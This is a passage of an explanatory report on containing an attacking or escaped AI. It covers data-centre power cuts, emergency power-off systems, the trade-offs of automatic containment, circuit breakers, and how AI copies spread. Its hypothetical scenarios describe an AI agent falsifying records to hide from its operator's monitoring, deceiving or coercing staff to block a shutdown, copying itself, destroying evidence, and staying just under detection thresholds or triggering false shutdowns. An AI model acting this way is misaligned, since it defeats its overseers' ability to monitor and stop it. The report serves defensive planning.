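For containment, the size of the cut matters most. No single connection point lost more than 85 MW in 2024, so disconnecting one ordinary data centre would hardly disturb a grid of this size. An order covering a whole region could disturb it much more. Dominion gives the maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main data-centre clusters as about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. If both were at their peak, cutting them together would remove about 1.7 times as much demand as the 2026 event did. Officials would have to warn the grid operator first and disconnect the sites in stages, unless waiting was more dangerous. They would also need to reconnect the sites gradually, because NERC warns that uncontrolled reconnection could upset the grid.

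### The emergency power-off button

Many data centres have an emergency power-off (EPO) system for fires and other dangers to life. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* explains that the system disconnects the grid supply, batteries and generators from one place. One purpose is to protect firefighters from electric shocks when they spray water into a room full of equipment. A fire alarm panel can also trigger the system, according to EPI-AP's *Is an EPO required for the DC to be certified for TIA-942?*.

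An emergency power off (EPO) stops an AI system in the room almost at once, but it stops everything else there too. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a button at each exit that shuts down the entire server room, and reserves it for threats to people's safety. US electrical rules require an EPO to cut the room's dedicated cooling as well. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* says the rules can apply to a room or to a designated zone. A data centre with separate zones could therefore cut power to one and leave the others running.

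Not every building has such a button. EC&M explains that the US requirement applies in exchange for being allowed to use more flexible wiring, and that there is an exception for "critical operations data systems". The owner of a data centre whose containment plan relies on an EPO therefore has to check first that it exists, and should also check that it disconnects any small batteries inside the racks. If those batteries keep the servers running after the cooling has stopped, the chips will heat up until their thermal limits slow them down or shut them off.

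People also press emergency power-off buttons by accident. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) calls the button "infamous" because people sometimes mistake it for a door release. Since 2011 the US electrical code has allowed the control to be outside the computer room, which reduces that risk and lets staff cut the power without entering. But an attacker who gained access to a networked fire panel might be able to trigger the shutdown deliberately.

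### Switching off a rack, a hall or the whole building

In an orderly shutdown, staff let programs save their work and then turn the servers off. In a partial shutdown, they open the breakers that feed particular racks or a single hall. An emergency power off (EPO) immediately cuts power to the whole room or building.

| Type of shutdown | Time to stop the AI once staff decide | Likely damage | Effect on other customers |
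|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Minutes to hours | Very little | They can move important services first |
| Partial, by rack or hall | Seconds to minutes, if staff know where the AI is running | Lost work and perhaps a few failed parts in the affected area | Only those in the same racks or hall lose service |
| Immediate, for the whole building | Seconds | Lost work throughout the building, and more parts that may fail on restart | All lose service without warning |

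Suppose the 40 MW data centre has ten halls of 4 MW each. An attacking AI is running on 12 racks in one hall, each using 100 kW, and another hall hosts the patient records of several hospitals. Cutting power to the 12 racks stops 3% of the building's computing, while cutting power to their whole hall stops 10%. In both cases the hospitals keep their records. Cutting power to the entire building stops the AI no faster, and nurses lose the records they use to check doses.

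Opening one breaker may not shut down even the 12 racks. Servers often have two power supplies, each on a separate line, so that they keep running if one fails. In that case, staff have to open the breakers on both lines. If the AI can move its work to other racks, they may need to cut power to the whole hall.

An orderly shutdown is the worst choice while an AI is still attacking, because the AI could use the extra time to copy itself or destroy evidence. The AI might also control the shutdown software. If nobody's safety depends on the network connection, the operator could reduce both dangers by disconnecting it first. The operator could then cut power to the racks and, if necessary, shut down the rest of the hall in an orderly way.

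### The Brown white paper

Colgan and colleagues treat a grid cut as the last of six possible steps against an AI system that its operators no longer control.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its logins voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It holds logins that nobody knows about |
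| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it | Internet carriers and operators of network hubs | One route remains open, or legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the data centre from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

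The paper considers a middle-range case, in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware that somebody can identify. It does not base its argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials might disregard legal obstacles in such an emergency. In the paper's case, a mid-sized company licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a colocation centre, a building that several companies share. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor its hardware.

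Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new logins for itself and demands payments presented as consulting fees. It also gives the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. By this point steps 1 to 3 have failed, but the computers are still in a building where somebody could turn them off.

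Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail. These include the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, backup power on site and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to find partly because running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so many smaller and less visible sites could host the agent. They add that a capable AI could obstruct the order by deceiving or coercing the people who would have to act, or by interfering with the computers that would carry it out.

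If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic way to get a lawful shutdown is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues therefore call a grid cut a weak backstop at best. They also object that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. One stalled bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

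US authorities have some power to disconnect data centres from the grid. Besides the Energy Department's action in the heatwave, a Texas law of June 2025 requires regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies, as Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers* reports. But both measures are meant for electricity shortages, so a judge might not accept an AI attack as a grid emergency, particularly if the grid was working normally. Even if a judge did, the data centre could switch to its generators.

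The middle-range case supports shutting down the racks more than cutting the grid connection. The colocation operator knows which racks its customer rents and can open their breakers without interrupting anyone else's service. Cutting the grid connection helps only if the operator refuses or cannot act, and the backup power has run out or been disabled. The legal obstacle in the paper therefore matters less where operators will cooperate, but the paper is right that a public authority should not have to depend on their goodwill.

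### Would a hand-operated disconnect solve the problem?

The engineering problem looks solvable. Barnett and colleagues write that shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution have a rapid physical shutdown that humans control and no cyberattack alone could bypass. Restarting the supply would require two people to prove their identity in person.

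Each hall in a data centre could have a hand-operated disconnect between the backup supply and the racks, on both power lines, with the cooling on a separate circuit. One person could then stop that hall's computers in seconds, whatever the AI had done to the building's software. The generators could keep running for the other halls.

How much time this saves depends on what else causes delay. Suppose the agent in Brown's scenario goes unnoticed for 21 days. Investigators take two days to find the building, a court takes five to order a shutdown, and the generators have two days of fuel. (All these times are invented.)

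| Response | Days until the AI stops |
|---|---|
| Court order to cut only the grid connection | 21 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 30 |
| Court order to use a hand-operated disconnect | 21 + 2 + 5 = 28 |
| The operator agrees to cut the racks without an order | 21 + 2 = 23 |

The new disconnect saves two days, compared with seven for the operator's cooperation. An operator who agrees to help can often stop the backup supply without the device, by opening breakers and turning off the batteries and generators by hand. The device is most useful when the building's control software has been compromised, or when officials have to act without the operator's staff. In the second case, the officials would need access to the building and somebody who knew which hall to disconnect.

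New grid rules may make the largest sites easier to find. In July 2026 the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres and similar users by the end of the year. Wharton describes a draft under which owners and operators would have to register sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The hypothetical 40 MW building would fall below the 50 MW threshold, as would many smaller sites that could run a trained model.

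A disconnect also creates a new way to cause harm. A disgruntled employee could use it to cut off a hospital's records, or an AI could trick staff into doing so with a false alarm. Requiring two people to cut the power would make a wrongful shutdown less likely, but would delay a necessary one if only one person was on shift. It seems reasonable to let one person cut power to a hall used for research and to require two for a hall that hosts emergency services, unless those services have a tested fallback elsewhere.

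The owner would also have to test the disconnect with the servers running, because the wiring diagram might not show a battery added after it was drawn. The test interrupts work in that hall, so it is easiest to do before the first customers move in.

A disconnect cuts power only to the hall where it is installed. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to succeed if an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

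## When should containment act without waiting for a human?

Staff with a hand-operated disconnect can stop a data-centre hall within seconds, but only once they have decided to use it. An automatic system avoids that delay, but it also acts on false alarms that a person might have recognised. It is worth having only if it prevents more harm in real attacks than it causes by acting on false alarms. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector is very accurate.

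### A rule for acting at once

Suppose an alarm sounds and the defenders can either contain the suspected attack automatically or wait for a person to review the alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, ΔL the harm they avoid by acting now instead of after the review, and C the cost of a false trigger. Acting at once pays on average when:

**p × ΔL > (1 − p) × C**

The rule omits the harm that containment causes during a real attack, because the defenders would cause it after the review anyway. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers sometimes dismiss real alarms, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June 2026, waiting does more harm and ΔL is larger.

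At the chemical plant, the crew took 15 minutes to agree on stopping production, and the attack cost $5,000 a minute, so ΔL is $75,000. A false trigger costs $60,000, so acting at once pays if the alarm is more than 44% likely to be real. If waiting those 15 minutes would let the vessel burst and cause $20 million of damage (another invented figure), acting at once would pay even if the alarm were only 0.3% likely to be real.

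### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a program monitors sessions, each of which is one period that an AI agent spends logged in to a computer system. One session in 100,000 is an attack. The program raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and in 0.1% of harmless sessions. (These figures are invented too.) Ten million sessions then include 100 attacks, and the program detects 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 sessions set off about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is:

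99 / (99 + 10,000) = 0.0098, or about 1%

ΔL must therefore be about 100 times C. For the chemical plant, that is more than $6 million, so it should not shut off the heating on this alarm alone unless a rupture is likely.

A second sensor can greatly change the result if the system acts only when both raise an alarm. The table uses the same ten million sessions.

| What triggers the action | Attacks detected, out of 100 | False triggers | Probability that the alarm is real | ΔL must exceed |
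|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 101 × C |
| That program and an equally accurate, independent sensor | 98 | 10 | 91% | 0.1 × C |
| That program and a weaker independent sensor, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 89 | 100 | 47% | 1.1 × C |
| That program and an equally accurate sensor that repeats one in ten of its false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% | 10 × C |

If the system needs two alarms before it acts, a less accurate but independent second sensor is more useful than an accurate one that makes some of the same mistakes as the detection program. Two programs that read the same network records may both misclassify an unusual software update, while a network monitor and a temperature gauge are less likely to be wrong together. But requiring two alarms means the system misses more attacks and has to wait for the slower sensor.

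An alarm is also more likely to be real once defenders know that an attack is under way. If one session in 100 on the affected network is hostile, a single alarm from the original program has a 91% chance of being real. A plant could therefore have a person review alarms on ordinary days and switch to automatic blocking after confirming an intrusion.

A temperature cut-out avoids most of this problem because its alarm is correct whenever the vessel is too hot, and a well-maintained gauge seldom gives a wrong reading.

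Real values for monitoring programs are harder to find, but an owner can estimate the false alarm rate by running a new system for a few months in a mode that only records the actions it would have taken.

The same calculation helps when a false trigger could kill someone. Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a hospital ward has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death. A system that relies on the single program would make about 101 false disconnections for each attack it detects, causing an average of 0.1 deaths. To outweigh those deaths, acting at once would have to save more than 0.1 lives, on average, in each attack detected.

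### Circuit breakers or escalation

Gruetzemacher bases the choice on the type of incident instead of the reliability of the alarm. For accidental loss of control, he recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic interruptions, prepared in advance, that trigger at a threshold and that people can reset quickly. His examples include halts in US share trading, automatic disconnections on electricity grids and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. If the trouble comes from many systems reacting to one another too fast, breaking the connections between them should end it.

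An adversary adapts to whatever responders do, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately against a hostile AI system. Higher authorities would approve the more severe measures, and each measure would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. He also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption would be justified to stop them.

| Class | Disruption | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
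|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI against the attacker |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks and emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating with other countries |
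| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false trigger could itself be a catastrophe. He allows a possible exception, with extreme thresholds, if people can no longer carry out containment properly.

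He also suggests using Class 1 or 2 measures once an incident has caused about as much damage as the measures themselves would. This keeps the response in proportion, but containment cannot undo past damage, so officials should compare the damage a measure would cause with the harm still to come, and allow for the chance that the alarm is false.

The distinction between accidents and adversaries is hardest to apply at the start, when a quick response matters most. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the two apart during detection. In one of his scenarios, AI systems throughout a country's infrastructure begin to coordinate in ways that look like a hostile plan, although none of them has one. In another, a capable system has just escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. It is an adversary, so his framework calls for authorised escalation, but waiting for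 authorisation might give it time to spread.

Check Point, a security company, gives almost the opposite advice. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the company wants to stop an agent immediately and automatically if an outsider has hijacked it, because a person cannot react at machine speed. It considers agents that pursue their tasks too eagerly a much more common problem, and would rather steer them back to safe behaviour. The two disagree partly because Check Point is discussing agents inside ordinary companies, while Gruetzemacher is concerned with catastrophes. His measures against an adversary also begin with isolating particular systems, which a company could automate.

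Responders who cannot yet tell an accident from an attack should choose their first action based on how quickly they must act, how much the action would affect and whether they can undo it. The cause matters more when they decide whether to restore service. An accidental overload may be safe to reset within minutes, but a hostile agent could be waiting for the reset. A sensible default is to let the system stop automatically, require a person to restart it, and treat the incident as hostile until somebody has checked the cause.

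### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that false data from one sensor had activated MCAS. When the pilots used an electric switch to correct the aircraft, MCAS reset and gave another nose-down command five seconds after they released the switch. Each command moved part of the tail by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with their main pitch control. On the first aircraft, a faulty repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor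 among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

Boeing changed MCAS to use both of the aircraft's sensors and to act only once each time they detect a steep angle. It also limited how far MCAS can move the tail, so the pilots keep enough control. The FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

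These changes would also make sense for automatic containment. Suppose a program wrongly disconnects a hospital ward from its drug records and does so again whenever staff restore the link. If the program could disconnect the ward only once per incident, staff could regain control. The ward would still need its printed records, because a nurse may be too busy to correct the program immediately.

The comparison is closest for machines that have to keep running. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but the chemical plant's vessel can cool down safely, so a false trip there mainly costs money. When two sensors disagree, it is therefore safer to shut off the vessel's heating, whereas it was safer for MCAS not to act.

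### CrowdStrike and a fault in every copy

Many organisations install the same defensive software on all their computers. One such product, Falcon, made by the US company CrowdStrike, looks for signs of attack and can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly.

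CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new detection rule that required 21 pieces of information, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing item. Earlier rules had accepted any value for that item, so neither CrowdStrike's tests nor its previous updates had exposed the mismatch.

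*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks. Of 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. Somebody had to repair each computer by hand, according to the paper. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Because the researchers observed the hospitals from outside, they could not always tell whether staff had another way to reach the same information.

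CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups if nothing goes wrong. It can withdraw a faulty rule, and customers can choose when and where to install updates. If the rule that crashed 8 million computers had reached only 1% of them before CrowdStrike noticed, it would have crashed 80,000.

A containment program on millions of computers could do similar damage by wrongly isolating them all, which would be a common-cause failure, although Falcon did not mistake anything for an attack in this outage. Staged updates reduce that risk but leave some computers without the newest protection during a fast attack. A company could update its research computers at once and its hospital customers an hour later, unless the attack was already aimed at hospitals. It should also test whether staff can undo a wrongful isolation, since the isolated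 computer may no longer receive remote commands.

### How protective devices helped to spread the Iberian blackout

Protective devices can each protect their own equipment correctly and still endanger the whole system. On 28 April 2025 the voltage on Spain's grid rose too high. Generators can help limit voltage by absorbing reactive power, energy that moves back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. When generators disconnected, the grid lost some of this capacity, so the voltage rose further and protective devices disconnected more generators.

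ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, shows that generators supplying 355 MW in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed after one more second by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Fully restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

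ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the wider grid. Both countries also had automatic defence plans that disconnected customers to save the rest of the system. These plans worked as intended but could not stop the collapse, because the problem was excess voltage, which disconnecting customers does not fix.

But a lack of automation also contributed. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff did not have time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E stresses that several factors combined to cause the blackout, and Modern Power Systems notes that the reasons for two of the early disconnections remain unknown. The blackout is therefore evidence for coordinating automatic protection rather than removing it.

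The comparison closely fits the electricity supply to data centres, where one wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026 set off a second. Computer networks lack this physical link, but something similar could happen if an automatic cut-off at one cloud centre sent its customers' traffic to another. The sudden increase there might look like an attack and trigger a second cut-off. Operators should test what happens when all their automatic protections act at once, as well as testing each one separately.

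### China's trading halts and the magnet effect

People may also change their behaviour when they know an automatic halt is coming. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers for its stock market. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. According to MIT Sloan, a US business school, the breakers halted trading on two of the first four trading days, and China quickly abolished the system.

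*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market to study such halts. As prices fall towards the threshold, they swing more sharply and trading increases, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and a plausible reason for it is that investors hurry to sell while they still can. According to the paper, market data support the model.

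*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, a study of intraday price data from China, however, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. There could still be an effect below the 5% threshold, but China's experience is disputed evidence.

This is the weakest of the four comparisons because an AI attacker doesn't behave like a crowd of nervous investors, but it might still adapt to a threshold. Suppose a plant pauses any agent that makes more than 100 changes to its controllers in an hour. An agent that discovers the rule could make 99 changes every hour, or 2,376 a day. It might also make its most harmful changes before the pause. A second limit of 500 changes a day would stop the slow approach, and rejecting dangerous set points would restrict the early changes.

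Keeping the thresholds for automatic containment secret would make them harder to evade, but also harder for honest staff to work with. Physical limits don't need to be secret. For example, an attacker who knows the pressure at which a relief valve opens still cannot stop it from opening.

### Provoking a shutdown on purpose

An attacker who wants to stop a plant can trigger its automatic shutdown by making harmless activity look dangerous. At $60,000 each, one false trigger a week would cost the chemical plant $3.12 million a year.

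The earlier estimate of *p* does not hold against such an attacker, because it used the 0.1% false-alarm rate from ordinary sessions and the attacker creates extra false alarms. If false alarms become ten times as common, the probability that an alarm from the single program is real falls from 1% to 0.1%, and ΔL must be about 1,000 times C.

Repeated shutdowns can also make a second, more damaging attack easier if they lead staff to bypass the cut-off. ETN reports a similar warning from Check Point about security measures that interrupt users' work too readily.

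It is uncertain how easily an AI system could provoke shutdowns. The intruders at Petro Rabigh apparently set off two by accident, so causing them deliberately might not be very difficult. But an attacker has to know enough about the protection to trigger it without revealing where the attack comes from. Owners should test how much false activity it takes to stop their own plant.

### Graded responses

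The best defence against provoked shutdowns is to choose a first automatic step that causes little disruption and is easy to undo, and to require stronger evidence for each more disruptive step. At the chemical plant, an alarm from the single program could block the agent's commands for ten minutes and return the controller to the last set point a person approved. Shutting off the heating would need confirmation from an independent temperature gauge. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example and assumes the gauge is as accurate as the program.

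| Automatic step | Evidence needed | Probability that the alarm is real | Cost of a false trigger (invented) | ΔL must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent and restore the approved set point | One alarm | 1% | $200 | About $20,000 |
| Shut off the heating | Two independent alarms | 91% | $60,000 | About $6,000 |

Both steps can be worth their cost at this plant, where acting 15 minutes sooner saves up to $75,000, but shutting off the heating on a single alarm would not be. An attacker who fakes the first alarm causes $200 of disruption, and would also have to make the gauge give a false reading to stop production. If the attacker set off the gauge by actually overheating the vessel, shutting off the heating would be the right response.

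A graded response should also affect as few people and machines as possible at first. But a hostile agent that loses one login may switch to another, so the system needs a rule for widening the response, such as disconnecting the affected part of the network when a second login behaves the same way.

A time limit on automatic blocks keeps a mistaken one from lasting all night when nobody is there to remove it. This is useful for logins and network links, where a longer outage does more harm. A time limit is unsafe for a machine that the system has put into its safe state, because the machine might restart while a technician is beside it. An attacker could also wait for a block to expire, so the system should alert a person as soon as it acts, and any second alarm should keep the block in place until somebody has reviewed it.

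Some products and proposed laws already allow for more than one level of response. TechTarget's *Why businesces need an AI agent kill switch* describes systems that offer brief pauses, hard stops and human intervention, and warns that these systems can disrupt legitimate agents. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

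Check Point proposes an even milder first step. Its system compares each action an agent plans with the task it was given, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative. In the company's experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without security measures. ETN points out that these were research experiments, not tests of a commercial product, and Check Point has an interest in selling the approach. Still, the approach could reduce the harm to legitimate work, a problem with all the stop signals in KILLBENCH. A hijacked agent may ignore the suggestion, so the system still needs to be able to block the action.

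### Which actions suit automation

Containment actions are best automated when a delay of seconds matters, staff can easily undo them and a false trigger endangers nobody. But "stop" must mean a specific safe action. The Cruise taxi, for example, pulled over while a pedestrian was underneath it. The table rates some common containment actions on these tests, assuming that the equipment works and that staff have tested any fallback.

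| Action | Speed needed | How easily staff can undo it | Danger to life from a false trigger | Suitable for automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a robot arm when someone comes too close | Under a second | Easily, after checking the area | Low, unless the arm traps someone or drops a load | Yes, through a separate safety circuit |
| Shut off a vessel's heating at a temperature limit | Seconds to minutes | A technician resets it | Low, if the contents can cool safely | Yes, without needing to detect an attack |
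| Pause a research agent's model | Seconds | Easily | Very low | Yes |
| Suspend one agent's login | Seconds to minutes | Easily | Low, unless the agent helps to run an essential service | Yes, with a time limit and an alert to staff |
| Disconnect a ventilator from the network | Minutes | Easily | Low only if it keeps running under local control | Yes, if it alerts a nurse and never stops the ventilator |
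| Cut power to particular racks | Seconds to minutes | Moderately, with some lost work | Depends on what the racks support | For research racks only; otherwise staff decide |
| Order a whole driverless fleet to stop | Seconds to minutes | Slowly, if cars block roads | High | No; a person should issue staged orders |
| Disconnect a hospital's entire network | Minutes | Slowly | High | No; staff should first confirm that the fallback works |
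| Delete an agent's accounts and files | Hours, once staff have isolated them | Often impossible | Depends on which services use them | No; staff should preserve the evidence first |
| Cut electricity to a region | Depends on the attack | Hours or longer | Very high | No |

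## What remains possible once an attacking AI has spread across many networks?

If an AI had copied itself to thousands of computers around the world and nobody knew where they all were, officials might consider cutting the electricity to whole regions. That makes little sense against an AI in one data centre, where staff could switch off a few racks instead. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to fight such a widespread system worldwide and concluded that none was likely to be reliable. The alternative is many coordinated local shutdowns, which would leave people without networks or power until somebody had removed the AI.

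### What the scenario assumes

Vermeer, who works at the US research organisation RAND, considers only the most extreme loss of control, in which an AI has spread worldwide or is about to, and officials have established that it is an imminent and catastrophic danger. He assumes that the AI is closely integrated with important computers and machines, can keep running without human maintenance, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

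Present evidence supports some of these assumptions much better than others. AI agents can break into well-defended networks, as the Zero Energy tests showed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from other companies' computers. But those agents depended on models that OpenAI was running on its own research computers. To spread independently, an AI would have to move a model's files to other people's machines and keep the model running there. The least plausible assumption for now is that an AI could survive without human maintenance, because data centres need technicians, spare parts and fuel. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

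RAND nevertheless took the scenario seriously enough to build a crisis exercise around a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. In a milder version that needs fewer assumptions, criminals could run a downloadable model on thousands of hijacked computers and maintain the copies themselves, and defenders would still have to find them all.

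### Finding the copies

To switch off an AI, defenders have to know which computers it is running on. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describe an optimistic case in which the AI has reached only a few data centres, which investigators can trace through their internet addresses and shut down. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and they think finding them all might be effectively impossible.

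Copies of an attacking AI would be harder to find and shut down on hijacked home computers than in data centres. A data centre has staff, a large electricity bill and a list of customers, while the owner of a hijacked home computer probably doesn't know about the intrusion and may have switched the computer off when investigators look for it. Defenders would need the help of five operators to shut down 5,000 copies running in five data centres. If the copies were in 5,000 homes instead, internet providers in dozens of countries might have to match addresses to customers and then persuade or force each one to disconnect.

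Hardware limits give defenders some help, because the most capable models need several data-centre chips and a home computer could run only a smaller model. An AI might split a large model across many home computers, but the model would run very slowly. So the copies that are hardest to find, such as those on home computers, may also be the least capable.

Barnett and colleagues also suggest ways to slow the spread that don't require finding copies of the AI. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, so that an AI could not easily rent computers or hire helpers. Publicity campaigns could discourage people from cooperating with it.

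### How copies multiply

The number of copies grows for as long as the AI makes new ones faster than defenders remove the old ones. In the early stages, when there are still plenty of vulnerable computers, this depends on:

**new copies made by each copy = copying rate × time until removal**

Defenders can end the outbreak if they remove copies of the AI quickly enough that each makes fewer than one other on average, even if the AI is faster than they are in other ways. Suppose each copy makes a new one every 20 minutes on average. If defenders remove each copy 30 minutes after it appears, it will have made an average of 1.5 others, and the total grows. If they remove it after 15 minutes, it will have made only 0.75, and the outbreak dies out.

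Before any removals begin, the growth follows from the doubling time:

**copies after a delay = copies at the start × 2^(delay / doubling time)**

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number doubles every 15 minutes, and officials need an hour to agree on a response. An hour contains four doublings, so they then face 16,000 copies. A team that can clean 500 computers an hour would have needed two hours for the original copies. It now needs 32, even if the copying stops at once. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. (All these figures are invented.)

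| Doubling time | Copies after a one-hour delay, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16,000 |
| 1 hour | 2,000 |
| 1 day | About 1,030 |

The size of the model limits how fast an AI can spread. If a large model's files take up a terabyte, sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. A small model of 10 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes. An AI could also spread a tiny program that sends queries to a model elsewhere. Copies of such a program might multiply within seconds, but they would all stop receiving instructions if somebody shut down the model.

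### The worm quarantine simulations

By 1991, researchers had applied the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses. In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used it in *Internet Quarantine* to calculate how quickly and how widely defenders would have to act to contain a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. They based their simulations on Code-Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy in *Code-Red*.

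The simulated internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable computers. Each infected computer tried ten random addresses a second. About one try in 12,000 succeeded, so an infected computer needed roughly 20 minutes to find its first victim.

The study compared two defences. In the first, every network blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours, the networks had to block each computer within 20 minutes of its infection, the same time an infected computer needed to infect one other. In the second, filters recognise the worm's code, so detecting one copy is enough to block every copy. This gave the networks two hours to respond and still meet the 1% limit.

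Faster worms left much less time. To keep infections to 10% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to act within three minutes with the first method or 18 minutes with the second. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 18 minutes for a limit of 1%.) At 1,000 addresses a second, they had to act within about two minutes even with the filters.

These times assume that every network takes part. When only the customer networks in 75% of the internet's administrative areas filtered their traffic, the original worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers, even with a reaction time of two hours. The 40 largest internet carriers could keep it below 5% of those computers by themselves, because so much traffic passes through them. But a worm ten times as fast still reached 18% of vulnerable computers when the 100 largest carriers filtered it, however quickly they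 reacted. Those carriers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers, and the worm spread through the rest.

A real worm soon exceeded even these speeds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that in January 2003 the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A committee would not have had time to meet and agree on a response.

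The study's exact timings do not apply to AI. A large model cannot spread as fast as a small worm, but an AI might choose its targets better than at random. It might also change its code from copy to copy, in which case filters would have to recognise each version separately and defenders would lose the main advantage of the second method. The study is still useful for its more general finding that containment across the internet has to start automatically and cover nearly every route.

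### An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions

Vermeer's most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to disable the computers, communications and power supplies that the AI needs. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics connected to them.

Nobody knows how many computers an electromagnetic pulse would disable. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to about a tenth, which would induce only 50 volts in the same wire. The way many data centres are built may therefore shield them well. The electricity grid is more exposed because its long lines pick up more of the pulse.

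One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

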